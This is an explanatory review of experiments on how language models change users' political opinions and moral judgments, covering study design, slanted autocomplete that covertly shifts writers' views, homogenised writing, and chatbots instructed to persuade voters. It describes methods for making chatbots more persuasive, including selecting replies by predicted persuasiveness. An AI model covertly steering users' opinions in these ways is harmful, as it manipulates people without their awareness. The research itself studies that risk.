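# Evidence that language models change users' opinions and moral judgments

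## How a change of mind is measured

People who write with a language model, argue with one or ask it for advice often answer questions about politics and morality differently afterwards. Since the early 2020s, psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have run experiments to find out how large these shifts are, what causes them and how long they last. Many people now consult the same few systems, so even a small average shift could in principle add up across a population. Most experiments test only whether one conversation changes one answer, which is easier to determine than whether such shifts add up.

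A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, which produces a system such as ChatGPT. These systems may offer to finish a sentence in an email, write the summary at the top of search results, or hold a conversation in which the user can object and get a reply. Some people also ask a chatbot what they ought to do about a personal problem. The influence is more visible in some of these uses than in others. Someone who debates immigration with a chatbot knows that immigration is the subject, but a person who accepts the suggested end of a sentence may not notice that the suggestion favors one side.

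### Belief, attitude, moral judgment and value

The paper *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes persuasion as altering "someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter". These three can change separately.

Suppose a woman is thinking about farrowing crates, the narrow pens in which many farms keep sows while they nurse their piglets. She has a factual belief that crates do little to protect piglets. Her attitude to a proposed ban, or her opinion of it, is how far she is for or against it, and she puts her support at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. She also makes a moral judgment, a verdict on a particular act, that her neighbour does wrong when he puts his sows in crates. These views rest on the value that cheap food does not justify animal suffering. A value is a general and fairly stable standard, and she applies this one to battery cages and animal testing too.

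Now a chatbot changes her belief by convincing her that crates stop sows from crushing their young. Her support for the ban drops to 55, and she may stop blaming the neighbour. Her values may not have changed, and may even be why the argument worked, since she cares about piglets too. Researchers who record only the 15-point drop cannot distinguish this from a change in what she cares about. To tell the difference, they would also have to ask about the cages and the animal tests, and ask again later. Most of the experiments measure attitudes, some measure moral judgments, and few measure values.

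### A typical experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used the standard design in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. After passing a short writing test, each participant was given a random political issue, rated their agreement with statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. Participants were then randomly assigned to talk with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position, read a 200-word message written by a model, or join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations could run from two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. Immediately afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again.

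Random assignment makes the people who talk to the model and those in the control group similar on average in everything else, including characteristics nobody measured. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 59 among people who talked to the model and from 50 to 51 in the control group. The persuasion effect is the difference between the groups afterwards, 59 − 51 = 8 points. This calculation excludes the control group's one-point rise because something other than the model's argument caused it, perhaps seeing the question a second time.

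Researchers don't strictly need to ask for people's opinions beforehand, but doing so makes the estimate much more precise, because people's earlier answers account for most of the variation in their later ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also asked people the same three policy questions before and after, following recent methodological advice in political science. The drawback is that participants learn early on which opinion the researchers are measuring.

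What the control group does can change the measured effect by a factor of three. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A 200-word message from the model moved readers by 6.9 points, so the conversation moved opinion only 3.6 points more than the message did. The 10.5 points are the total effect of the conversation, of which 3.6 points are what the back-and-forth added to the text.

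Another way to measure a change of mind is to compare people who were persuaded in opposite directions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had American voters talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. People who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.06 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who talked to the pro-Trump one. Compared with their own earlier answers, they had moved 2.13 points toward her. In the Canadian version of the experiment, the figures for Mark Carney were 8.43 and 4.99. The larger figure in each pair includes the effect of the opposing chatbot, and the smaller one has no control group to separate the chatbot's effect from that of being asked twice.

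Many researchers prefer an active control, a comparison group that also talks to a chatbot, but about something unrelated. Both groups then spend similar time and effort and have the same novel experience, so only the content differs. Earlier studies of persuasion also used active controls. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, showed their control group a car insurance advert instead of a campaign advert. Broockman and Kalla (2016), who studied door-to-door conversations about transgender people, sent canvassers to talk to the control group about recycling. This also let them limit the comparison to people in both groups who opened the door.

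### Three units and how to convert them

Studies report changes of mind in points on a 0 to 100 scale, as the percentage of people who change a yes/no answer, or as a standardised effect, written d. To get d, researchers divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a difference of 5 points gives d = 0.2.

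If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of d = 0.2 moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile of where people stood before. An effect of d = 0.1 shifts a 50/50 split on a question to about 54/46. The same effect changes fewer answers when opinion is lopsided, because fewer people are close to switching sides.

| Standardised effect (d) | Points on a 0–100 scale, if the standard deviation is 25 | Where the middle person ends up | A 50/50 split becomes | A 20/80 split becomes |
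|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 54th percentile | 54/46 | 23/77 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 58th percentile | 58/42 | 26/74 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 69th percentile | 69/31 | 37/63 |

Opinions often don't follow a bell curve, especially opinions about famous politicians, and then converting an average shift into a share of people who changed sides fails. If a chatbot moves everyone up 3 points on a 100-point scale, the average shift is 3 points wherever people started. But if half the population started at 5 and half at 95, nobody crosses the middle, whereas if everyone started at 49, the entire population changes sides. Researchers commonly use "percentage points" for both kinds of number. The 10.5 that Hackenburg and colleagues report is a distance on a scale, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. The 3.06 that Lin and colleagues report for vote choice does refer to a share of people, so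 the two figures should not be compared directly.

An anonymous referee argued in the *Peer Review File* (2025) for the Lin paper that a supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has changed very little, and that the people of interest are those who cross 50. Two other referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, asked what the middle of a scale from "strong Harris" to "strong Trump" means, since a person at 50 might like both candidates, dislike both or not care. A scale also can't record an increase in people who start at its maximum. When Lin and colleagues asked Harris supporters how likely they were to vote, the pro-Harris chatbot produced answers 5.16 points higher than the pro-Trump one among people who had started below 100. The difference was only 0.53 points among people who had started at 100.

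Relative figures can mislead too. Hackenburg and colleagues report that telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive, which is a rise of 2.26 points, from 8.34 to 10.60.

### Weak spots in the design

Chance can produce an impressive result in any single experiment. Coppock and colleagues repeated essentially the same experiment week after week and found an average effect close to zero, but individual weeks ranged from almost half a scale point in the wrong direction to more than 0.4 in the right one, on a five-point scale. Had journals printed only the statistically significant weeks, theorists would have had a handful of large effects to explain. (The published paper put the top of that range above 0.5. A later sheet of *Errata* corrects this and seven other slips, none of which alters a conclusion.)

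The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers deposit their hypotheses, measures and planned analyses in a public archive before they see the data, so that readers can tell planned tests from later ones. Lin and colleagues, for instance, label their American vote-choice results exploratory. But preregistration doesn't prevent the false positives that come from running many tests. Their American experiment included 78 tests on the likelihood of voting alone, and at the usual 5% threshold about four of those would look significant even if the chatbots had no effect. A referee raised this problem, and the final version of the paper includes a correction for it.

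Demand effects, in which participants guess what result the researchers hope for and oblige them, are harder to deal with. Guessing is easy for a person who rates a policy, listens to nine minutes of argument for it and then rates it again on the same scale. An ordinary control group does not protect against this, because only the treated group hears an argument that suggests which answer the researchers want. Lin and colleagues told participants that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral, and revealed only at the end that it had instructions to persuade. Broockman and Kalla went further by presenting their questionnaires as a general opinion survey with no link to the canvassers and placing the few relevant questions among dozens of others.

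Demand effects, where participants answer in a way they hope will please the researchers, probably inflate the overall size of an effect more than they distort comparisons between models. In one experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and another by 8.6. Both groups filled in the same questionnaire, so demand effects can hardly account for the gap.

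Attrition means that people leave before the final question. It does the most damage when it differs between groups. If people irritated by a chatbot quit, for example, the chatbot will look more persuasive than it was, because only the others are measured. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some sign that the losses differed by condition. They reran the analysis assuming that no one who left had changed their opinion at all, and the main results held. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment, 1,530 of 1,694 people finished, and the researchers found no sign that either chatbot caused more people to leave.

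People who take part in these studies may respond differently from the wider public. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants, and accepted only people who were fluent in English and passed the writing test. Random assignment keeps the comparison within such a sample fair but does not make the sample resemble the public. One referee of the Lin paper suspected that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than others. An expert whom Science Media Centre Spain quoted on the 2025 studies said that informed consent and a briefing beforehand make the situation unlike a real campaign. Payment also gives participants a reason to stay and read, and Hackenburg and colleagues question how many people would sit through a long, dense political discussion with a machine in their own time.

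### What persuasion looked like before chatbots

Political scientists came to this subject expecting small effects. Coppock and colleagues tested 49 adverts from the 2016 American presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advert moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Social scientists often suggest that such small averages conceal large effects on some people or from some kinds of advert. Coppock and colleagues designed their study to test this, and found that the effects differed little between Democrats and Republicans, contested and safe states, or attacks and praise.

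These effects were measured minutes after viewing. Field experiments found smaller ones. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones and found an average effect of zero on whom people voted for. Campaigns did have an effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spent heavily on finding persuadable voters. They also had an effect when they contacted voters long before the election and measured the result immediately, but that effect faded. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran adverts that were viewed more than 1.1 million times, compared actual votes by precinct, and found a small effect.

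The doorstep study by Broockman and Kalla is the best-known evidence on the other side. In Miami, 56 canvassers talked with voters for about ten minutes and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to connect that with the experience of transgender people. The researchers assigned 1,825 people to either this conversation or one about recycling, and 501 of them came to the door. Those who talked about transgender people rated them about 10 points warmer on a "feeling thermometer", a scale of warmth towards a group, than those who talked about recycling. By comparison, the average American's warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The greater acceptance was still present three months later among the 385 people who answered the last survey.

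The effect on support for a law against discrimination was less clear. The groups did not differ after three days or three weeks. A gap of 0.36 on a scale from −3 to +3 appeared at six weeks, once the survey explained the word "transgender". At three months it was 0.30, which is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. *Science* had also retracted an earlier canvassing paper by LaCour and Green in May 2015, and PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* reports LaCour's statement that the original data no longer existed. Broockman and Kalla collected their own data, so their finding does not depend on that paper, but it comes from one county and a few hundred people, and they could not say which part of the conversation caused the change. Conversation alone cannot explain it, since the nine field experiments they later ran on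 personal contact by campaigns found an average effect of zero.

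## Writing with an assistant that favours one side

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported the experiment that started research into whether an autocomplete tool can change what people think about public issues. Such a tool only offers to finish a sentence that someone has already begun, whereas campaign adverts and canvassers argue openly. Jakesch and colleagues called the effect latent persuasion, meaning influence from a tool that makes some views easier to express than others. The nearest older idea is the nudge, where a designer changes what people choose by making one option more convenient, for instance by listing it first. A lean in a language model is harder to find than the order of a list, and it may be accidental and unknown to the developer.

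Researchers already knew that slanted suggestions change what people write. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text and gender stereotypes, recounts earlier findings that people write more positive reviews with a tool that leans positive and more negative reviews with one that leans negative. These findings don't show that the writers' opinions changed, because a person can write a kinder review of a restaurant without thinking better of the food.

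### Is social media good for society?

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 American adults to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in reply to a post on a mock-up of the discussion site Reddit. They randomly assigned 507 participants to a control group that wrote without help. Another 508 wrote with suggestions from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that argued that social media is good for society, and 491 wrote with suggestions that argued the opposite.

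The researchers steered GPT-3 with hidden instructions. Whenever a participant stopped typing, the software sent the draft to the model, preceded by an instruction to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. When a participant argued firmly for the other side, the model's suggestions followed the participant's view instead, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction, just before the participant's latest sentence, to write one more sentence in favour of the chosen view. Raters judged a sample of the suggestions and found that 86% of the complete sentences took the intended side, compared with 62% of the suggestions that only finished a sentence the participant had begun.

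A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the participant paused. It was at least two sentences long, and the software spelled it out in grey, letter by letter, as if a co-author were typing. Participants could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or keep typing.

Independent judges then labelled the sentences. In the control group, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad and 28% that it is good. Participants with the favourable assistant had about twice the odds of arguing that it is good, which would raise the share from 28% to about 44%. The critical assistant doubled the odds of arguing that it is bad. Few people just pressed tab to get paid sooner, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the model. In the remaining quarter, they usually typed the first few words and took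 the model's ending. Convenience played some part, since people who finished within 160 seconds leaned about twice as far towards the model's side as people who took four to six minutes.

The survey that followed asked whether social media is good for society. In the control group 35% said yes, compared with 45% of people who had written with the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinions in the opposite direction (d = 0.19). The effect on the posts was more than twice as large, at about d = 0.5, so a text written with an assistant is a poor guide to how much the writer's opinion has changed.

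Most participants didn't notice the slant. Among those whose own view seemed to match the model's, 10% said the suggestions were not balanced. Among those whose view the model contradicted, 30% said so, and more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only about a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought the assistant had affected their argument.

These last figures are less reliable than the main result, because Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for participants' opinions beforehand. They worried that people who had just stated an opinion would feel bound to defend it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had believed before the task, and used the answers to sort them into those who agreed with the model and those who didn't. But the assistant had shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. People either misremembered their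 earlier views or adjusted them to fit their current ones. Random assignment protects the comparison of 45% with 35% from this problem, but the data don't show how far any individual moved.

The control group had no assistant, so it was not an active control. Comparing the two groups whose assistants favoured opposite sides partly makes up for this. Both groups had the same interface and interruptions, but their opinions ended up roughly d = 0.4 apart, which only the slant can explain. The experiment had no group with an unsteered assistant, which would have shown how ordinary autocomplete affects opinion.

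Demand effects seem less serious here than in an open persuasion experiment. The researchers separated the writing from the key question, and when they asked participants the study's purpose, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions.

It is harder to judge how far the result generalises. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as the topic because few people hold entrenched views on it, and they made the model far more one-sided than a commercial product is likely to be. But participants used the tool only once, for about six minutes, and the model is several generations old. A later section covers how far ordinary chatbots lean without instructions.

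### Contested policies and failed warnings

Four of the five researchers and two new colleagues ran a larger test on issues that divide voters, rather than on social media. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both designs. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. Afterwards, everyone answered the question about testing, which was placed among several unrelated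 ones to guard against demand effects.

People who wrote with the slanted tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, close to the effect of a conversation with GPT-4.5 in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and about ten times the effect of the average campaign advert that Coppock and colleagues tested. Part of the gap with the adverts is probably because most Americans had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016, while fewer have thought hard about standardised tests.

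The second experiment addressed the main weakness of the 2023 study by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each participant then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that when a participant began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view", the assistant suggested the argument that execution is a cruel and unusual punishment and so violates the American constitution. Participants who received suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the model's, while the control group did not move. However, the suggestions on each topic leaned in only one direction, so the experiment lacked the pair of opposed assistants that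 made the earlier one convincing on the interface question.

About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that the tool had influenced them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they started and told others immediately after they finished, but neither reduced the shift. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, told Dolan that the team had expected the advance warning to work because similar interventions have had some success against misinformation.

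Warnings also had no reliable effect in an experiment where the AI wrote whole paragraphs. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 669 people in the UK to write political opinion paragraphs, then to edit AI-written versions until they matched their views. Some had to click through a notice, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, before editing and again before choosing which version they preferred. People without a notice edited the AI's paragraph 23% of the time, and the notices did not reliably change that rate or how often people preferred the AI's version.

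Why would a warning do nothing? If a slant worked by deception, exposing it should help. But a person who has read a sensible argument for testing, and agrees with it, has no particular reason to drop it on learning that the tool was picking arguments from one side. The missing arguments are what would change her mind, and a warning doesn't supply them. Nobody has yet tried showing those arguments next to the slanted suggestion. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning has to appear at the moment of writing to have any effect. (Labels that tell a reader an AI wrote a message are a different measure, and come up with the persuasion dialogues.)

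The experiments measured people's views on policies minutes after they wrote the essay, and no one knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or whether repeated use adds to it. The results therefore can't support a figure like the one Mor Naaman, the team's senior researcher, gave Science News when he said that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to flip an election.

### What moves the writer's opinion

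Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not design their experiments to identify a mechanism, and several are plausible. The suggestions may contain arguments that the writer had not thought of. Jakesch and colleagues doubted that this fully explained the effect, because posts favoured the model's side from the first sentence, whereas people persuaded by arguments should shift gradually. That is weak evidence, since the first suggestion can contain a good argument. The 2026 experiment tested the explanation better by showing some people the model's arguments as a fixed list. They shifted less than people who saw the arguments while writing, so information alone can't account for the whole effect. But unlike autocomplete, the list came all at once, was easy to skim, and did not adapt to the sentence the writer was working on.

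Social pressure is a second possible explanation. People may go along with a writing assistant as they would with a knowledgeable colleague, and participants in the 2023 experiment did see the tool as knowledgeable. Even among those whose view it contradicted, only 15% said it lacked knowledge. But the researchers had presented it as a tool, without a name or personality, and participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to agree. An experiment could test this explanation by showing all writers the same suggestions but giving the assistant a human-like persona for half of them.

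A third idea, from older psychology, is Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people with no firm opinion infer what they think from what they have done. A woman who has just accepted three suggested sentences against social media concludes that she must be rather critical of it. Two related theories lead to the same prediction for different reasons. In cognitive dissonance, she feels uncomfortable about having written something she doesn't quite believe, and adjusts her stated opinion to match. In biased scanning, writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and she is still thinking of them when she answers the survey.

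Roughly 30% of the participants with autocomplete in the first 2026 experiment accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions shifted too, which would not be expected if the shift came only from writing the suggested text. This comparison is weaker than the main one because participants chose whether to accept suggestions. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the model accepted less of its text, so those who accepted none in the 2026 experiment were probably more opposed to its position from the start, which would make their shift look smaller than it was.

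The people who refused suggestions do not disprove the theory if suggestions can shape even the sentences that people type themselves. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found signs that they can. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then replayed each session to the writer keystroke by keystroke and asked what they had been thinking. One participant described pausing to work out the next thought when a suggested sentence appeared: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another said that judging a sentence took less effort than coming up with one.

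Bhat and colleagues used these interviews to describe a process they call reactive writing. A suggestion captures the writer's attention before she has finished thinking. She then considers whether she agrees with it, and her standard can be low, as several people accepted text merely because it did not contradict them. Finally she adapts it, adding her own examples and wording but usually keeping the idea. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media and took the critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Two others said that after a few good suggestions they began to press tab without reading to the end. Participants felt in control because they could delete what they had accepted, but they could not control which ideas the tool offered.

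The suggestions also steered people who resisted them. One writer with a favourable assistant was annoyed by its cheerful tone and wrote rebuttals, which were still about the subjects it had suggested.

To see whether this held beyond 19 people, Bhat and colleagues analysed keystroke logs from 1,291 usable sessions of the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a four-minute session. Based on the control group's pauses, the researchers estimated that those writers would have seen suggestions for only 72 seconds, so people with an assistant probably spent the extra time reading and judging the suggestions.

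The researchers then used a language model to sort the text into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and global connections. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the essays written with it. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering it as writers who saw none. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when counting only the words people typed themselves.

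That last figure matters most for the refusers, but some of the correlation must come from writers' topics shaping the suggestions. The model continues whatever the writer has typed, so somebody who was already going to write about loneliness would receive suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues say their work is not strictly causal. The comparison between groups is more reliable because the critical assistant was assigned at random, and the group that got it wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did.

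The attention account explains well how a suggestion ends up in the essay. Explaining how the essay then changes the writer's opinion still requires something like self-perception or biased scanning, because Bhat and colleagues analysed only what people wrote, not their survey answers. They propose moving suggestions that could change a writer's direction out of the line of text and into a side panel, to be read when the writer chooses. This design could also be used to test whether captured attention drives the change in opinion. If it does, the same slanted suggestions should change opinions less when they appear in the panel. Naaman similarly turns to AI in his own work only after he has written down his own thoughts.

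Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman co-wrote all three studies, and two of the three use the same sessions. A replication by an independent team would add more to this evidence than another experiment on the same platform.

### Assistants that make people write alike

A model can push many writers in the same direction without anyone steering it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Participants wrote in English about a favourite food, a festival and a celebrity, and drafted an email asking their boss for leave. About half had autocomplete from GPT-4o, which was not instructed to favour any culture. It still favoured one, as its first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi and its first festival suggestion was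 always Christmas.

Agarwal and colleagues turned each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between essays by Indians and Americans was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The suggestions moved Indians' essays toward unaided American writing (d = 0.22) more than they moved Americans' essays toward unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12). A simple classifier that guessed the author's country was right for 90.6% of essays without suggestions and 83.5% with them. Its accuracy on the leave request, which mentions no food or festivals, fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the tool had changed more than the choice of subject. Accounts of Diwali written with suggestions still mentioned sweets, gifts and family gatherings but tended to leave out the worship of Laxmi.

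The similarity scores are less precise than they look. They come from thousands of pairs of essays, but only 53 people wrote the unassisted ones, and pairs that share an author are not independent. Changes in what people chose to write about were slight. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 out of 24 Indians without suggestions and 5 out of 36 with them. Agarwal and colleagues also gave everyone a short questionnaire about values, which is rare in this kind of research, but used it only to confirm that the two countries differed. They did not report whether people who had just written with the tool answered it differently from people who hadn't.

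Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions in one task, compared with 19% for Americans. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), which extends the question from autocomplete to whole emails, reports that a separate study by Gao and colleagues found the same kind of difference. How similar people's writing becomes also depends on the model. *When Stereotypes GTG* cites work by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity between essays depended on how varied the assistant's suggestions were.

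Drafts written by AI can make political writers seem more extreme and more confident. In the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 people in the UK wrote opinion paragraphs, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT produced alternatives from the writer's rating, bullet points or full text. Writers preferred the AI's version 63% of the time. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On a 0 to 100 scale, they judged the writers of the AI versions to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. They also saw these writers as more alike on 22 of 29 measures. The tools did not push anyone to the left or the right, but they made people sound surer of their own side. This effect was weaker, but still present, when the writer supplied a finished paragraph and asked only for improvements.

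Most writers said they did not want to sound more extreme, yet they approved text that made them sound that way. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not fix the problem. Having it produce several drafts and picking the one closest to the writer's stance cut the exaggeration by about half, but fewer writers preferred the result (49%, down from 59%) because it also made them sound less clear and confident.

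Röttger and colleagues did not ask the writers whether they had come to hold the stronger opinion themselves. Self-perception theory predicts that some would have, since they had just approved it as their own. The researchers did have another group of nearly 8,000 people rate their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI versions shifted these readers 1.4 points further on average than the human ones. The AI versions had no significant advantage when the AI had only slightly changed the impression the paragraph gave, and a 2.9-point advantage when it had changed that impression a lot.

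## Conversations with models told to change political opinions

Researchers have tested chatbots instructed to persuade people to support a candidate or policy, in conversations where the person can object and get a reply. Measured right after the conversation, opinions have shifted by between about 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale, for American presidential candidates, and about 14 points, for British policies that expert debaters picked because they expected to argue them well. Much of the research since 2025 is about why the effect varies so much.

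### Voters in three countries

Lin and colleagues ran their experiment before three elections, starting with more than 2,300 Americans about two months before the 2024 vote. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The larger shift is about four times the effect of adverts that other researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. In 2025 the team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, and opposition voters there moved by about 10 points.

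The reason for the gap is a matter of judgment, because people can't be randomly assigned to a country. The most likely reason is that Americans had already made up their minds about Trump, who was running for the third time, whereas Mark Carney had become Canada's prime minister only weeks before the election. Two other findings fit this explanation. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the largest shift came from 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, and people who knew less about politics moved further. Poland fits less well, because one of its two main candidates, Rafał Trzaskowski, had already run for president in 2020.

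In Canada and Poland, the researchers also barred some chatbots from using facts. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports that these chatbots were much less persuasive. Pennycook and Rand were also senior authors of the election study. The result suggested that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information. The British experiments tested this explanation alongside several others.

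### Size, training, instructions and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to know which features make one chatbot more persuasive than another, and tested 19 models on 707 policy issues.

To test the effect of model size, the researchers used open models, which anyone can download and modify, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They gave each model the same final training on 100,000 ordinary conversations, so that the models differed in little besides size. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added 1.83 points to its effect on users' opinions.

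Among commercial models, those trained with more computing power were not always more persuasive. xAI's Grok-3 probably took about 12 times as much computing power to train as OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it moved people's opinions by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer of two versions of GPT-4o. The two versions were thought to be the same size, yet the newer one beat the older by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The researchers estimated that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. The difference between the two versions must come from post-training, the later stage in which a developer adjusts how a model behaves, and outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed.

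Post-training can also aim at persuasion directly. The researchers first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, but this made no reliable difference. They then trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models. It raised Llama3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o, so a group with little money could build a model about as persuasive as a leading company's from the previous year. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

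The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Five others each named a technique, such as telling stories, showing that similar people agree, appealing to the person's moral values or supplying many facts. Another offered all the techniques at once, and the last told the model to listen to the person's views before arguing. The prompt to supply many facts beat the basic one by 2.3 points, and the next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4. Appealing to moral values and listening first both did worse than the basic prompt. The Miami canvassers had a large effect by listening first on the doorstep, so a method that works face to face may not work in a text chat.

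Much of the public worry about AI persuasion concerns microtargeting, which means fitting a message to what a campaign knows about each person. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's initial rating and written explanation, and in later experiments nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI. Personal data added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Findings on single messages conflict. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites several studies from 2024 in which personalisation made messages more persuasive, and one by Hackenburg and Margetts in which microtargeted messages did no better than general ones. Personal data has less to add in a conversation, because any chatbot learns what people think from what they type. The 0.43 points are only the extra effect of supplying personal data, so they don't show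 that responding to individuals is useless.

| Change to the chatbot | Points added to the persuasion effect |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.3 |
| Information prompt instead of the basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Ten times the computing power, all models together | 1.6 |
| Choosing each reply by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.6 |
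| Personal data | 0.4 |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The researchers also estimated how persuasive a chatbot with the best combination of these features could be. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. Those conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who were initially opposed, they moved opinions by 26.5 points.

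### Against campaign adverts

A chatbot matters more to an election if it persuades voters better than what campaigns already do. Lin and colleagues could compare their chatbots only with adverts that other researchers had tested on other people in earlier years. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested both in one survey, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to one of three groups. The first talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The second watched a 30 to 60 second video of a person arguing for the same policy, and the third watched a video unrelated to politics.

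Compared with the unrelated video, support for the policy was 20.3 percentage points higher after the chatbot and 13.5 points higher after the political video. These figures are differences in the share of people who agreed with the policy at all, because the researchers reduced a five-point scale to yes or no. They can't be compared directly with the British shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

The chatbot's lead over the video is reliable, but the chatbot took more of the participants' time. The typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, while the video lasted a minute at most, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot is more persuasive than ten minutes of adverts. The video's effect is also surprisingly large, given that Coppock and colleagues found that adverts changed voting intentions in 2016 by 0.7 percentage points. The subject probably explains much of that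 difference, since most people have thought less about college fees for immigrants than about Hillary Clinton.

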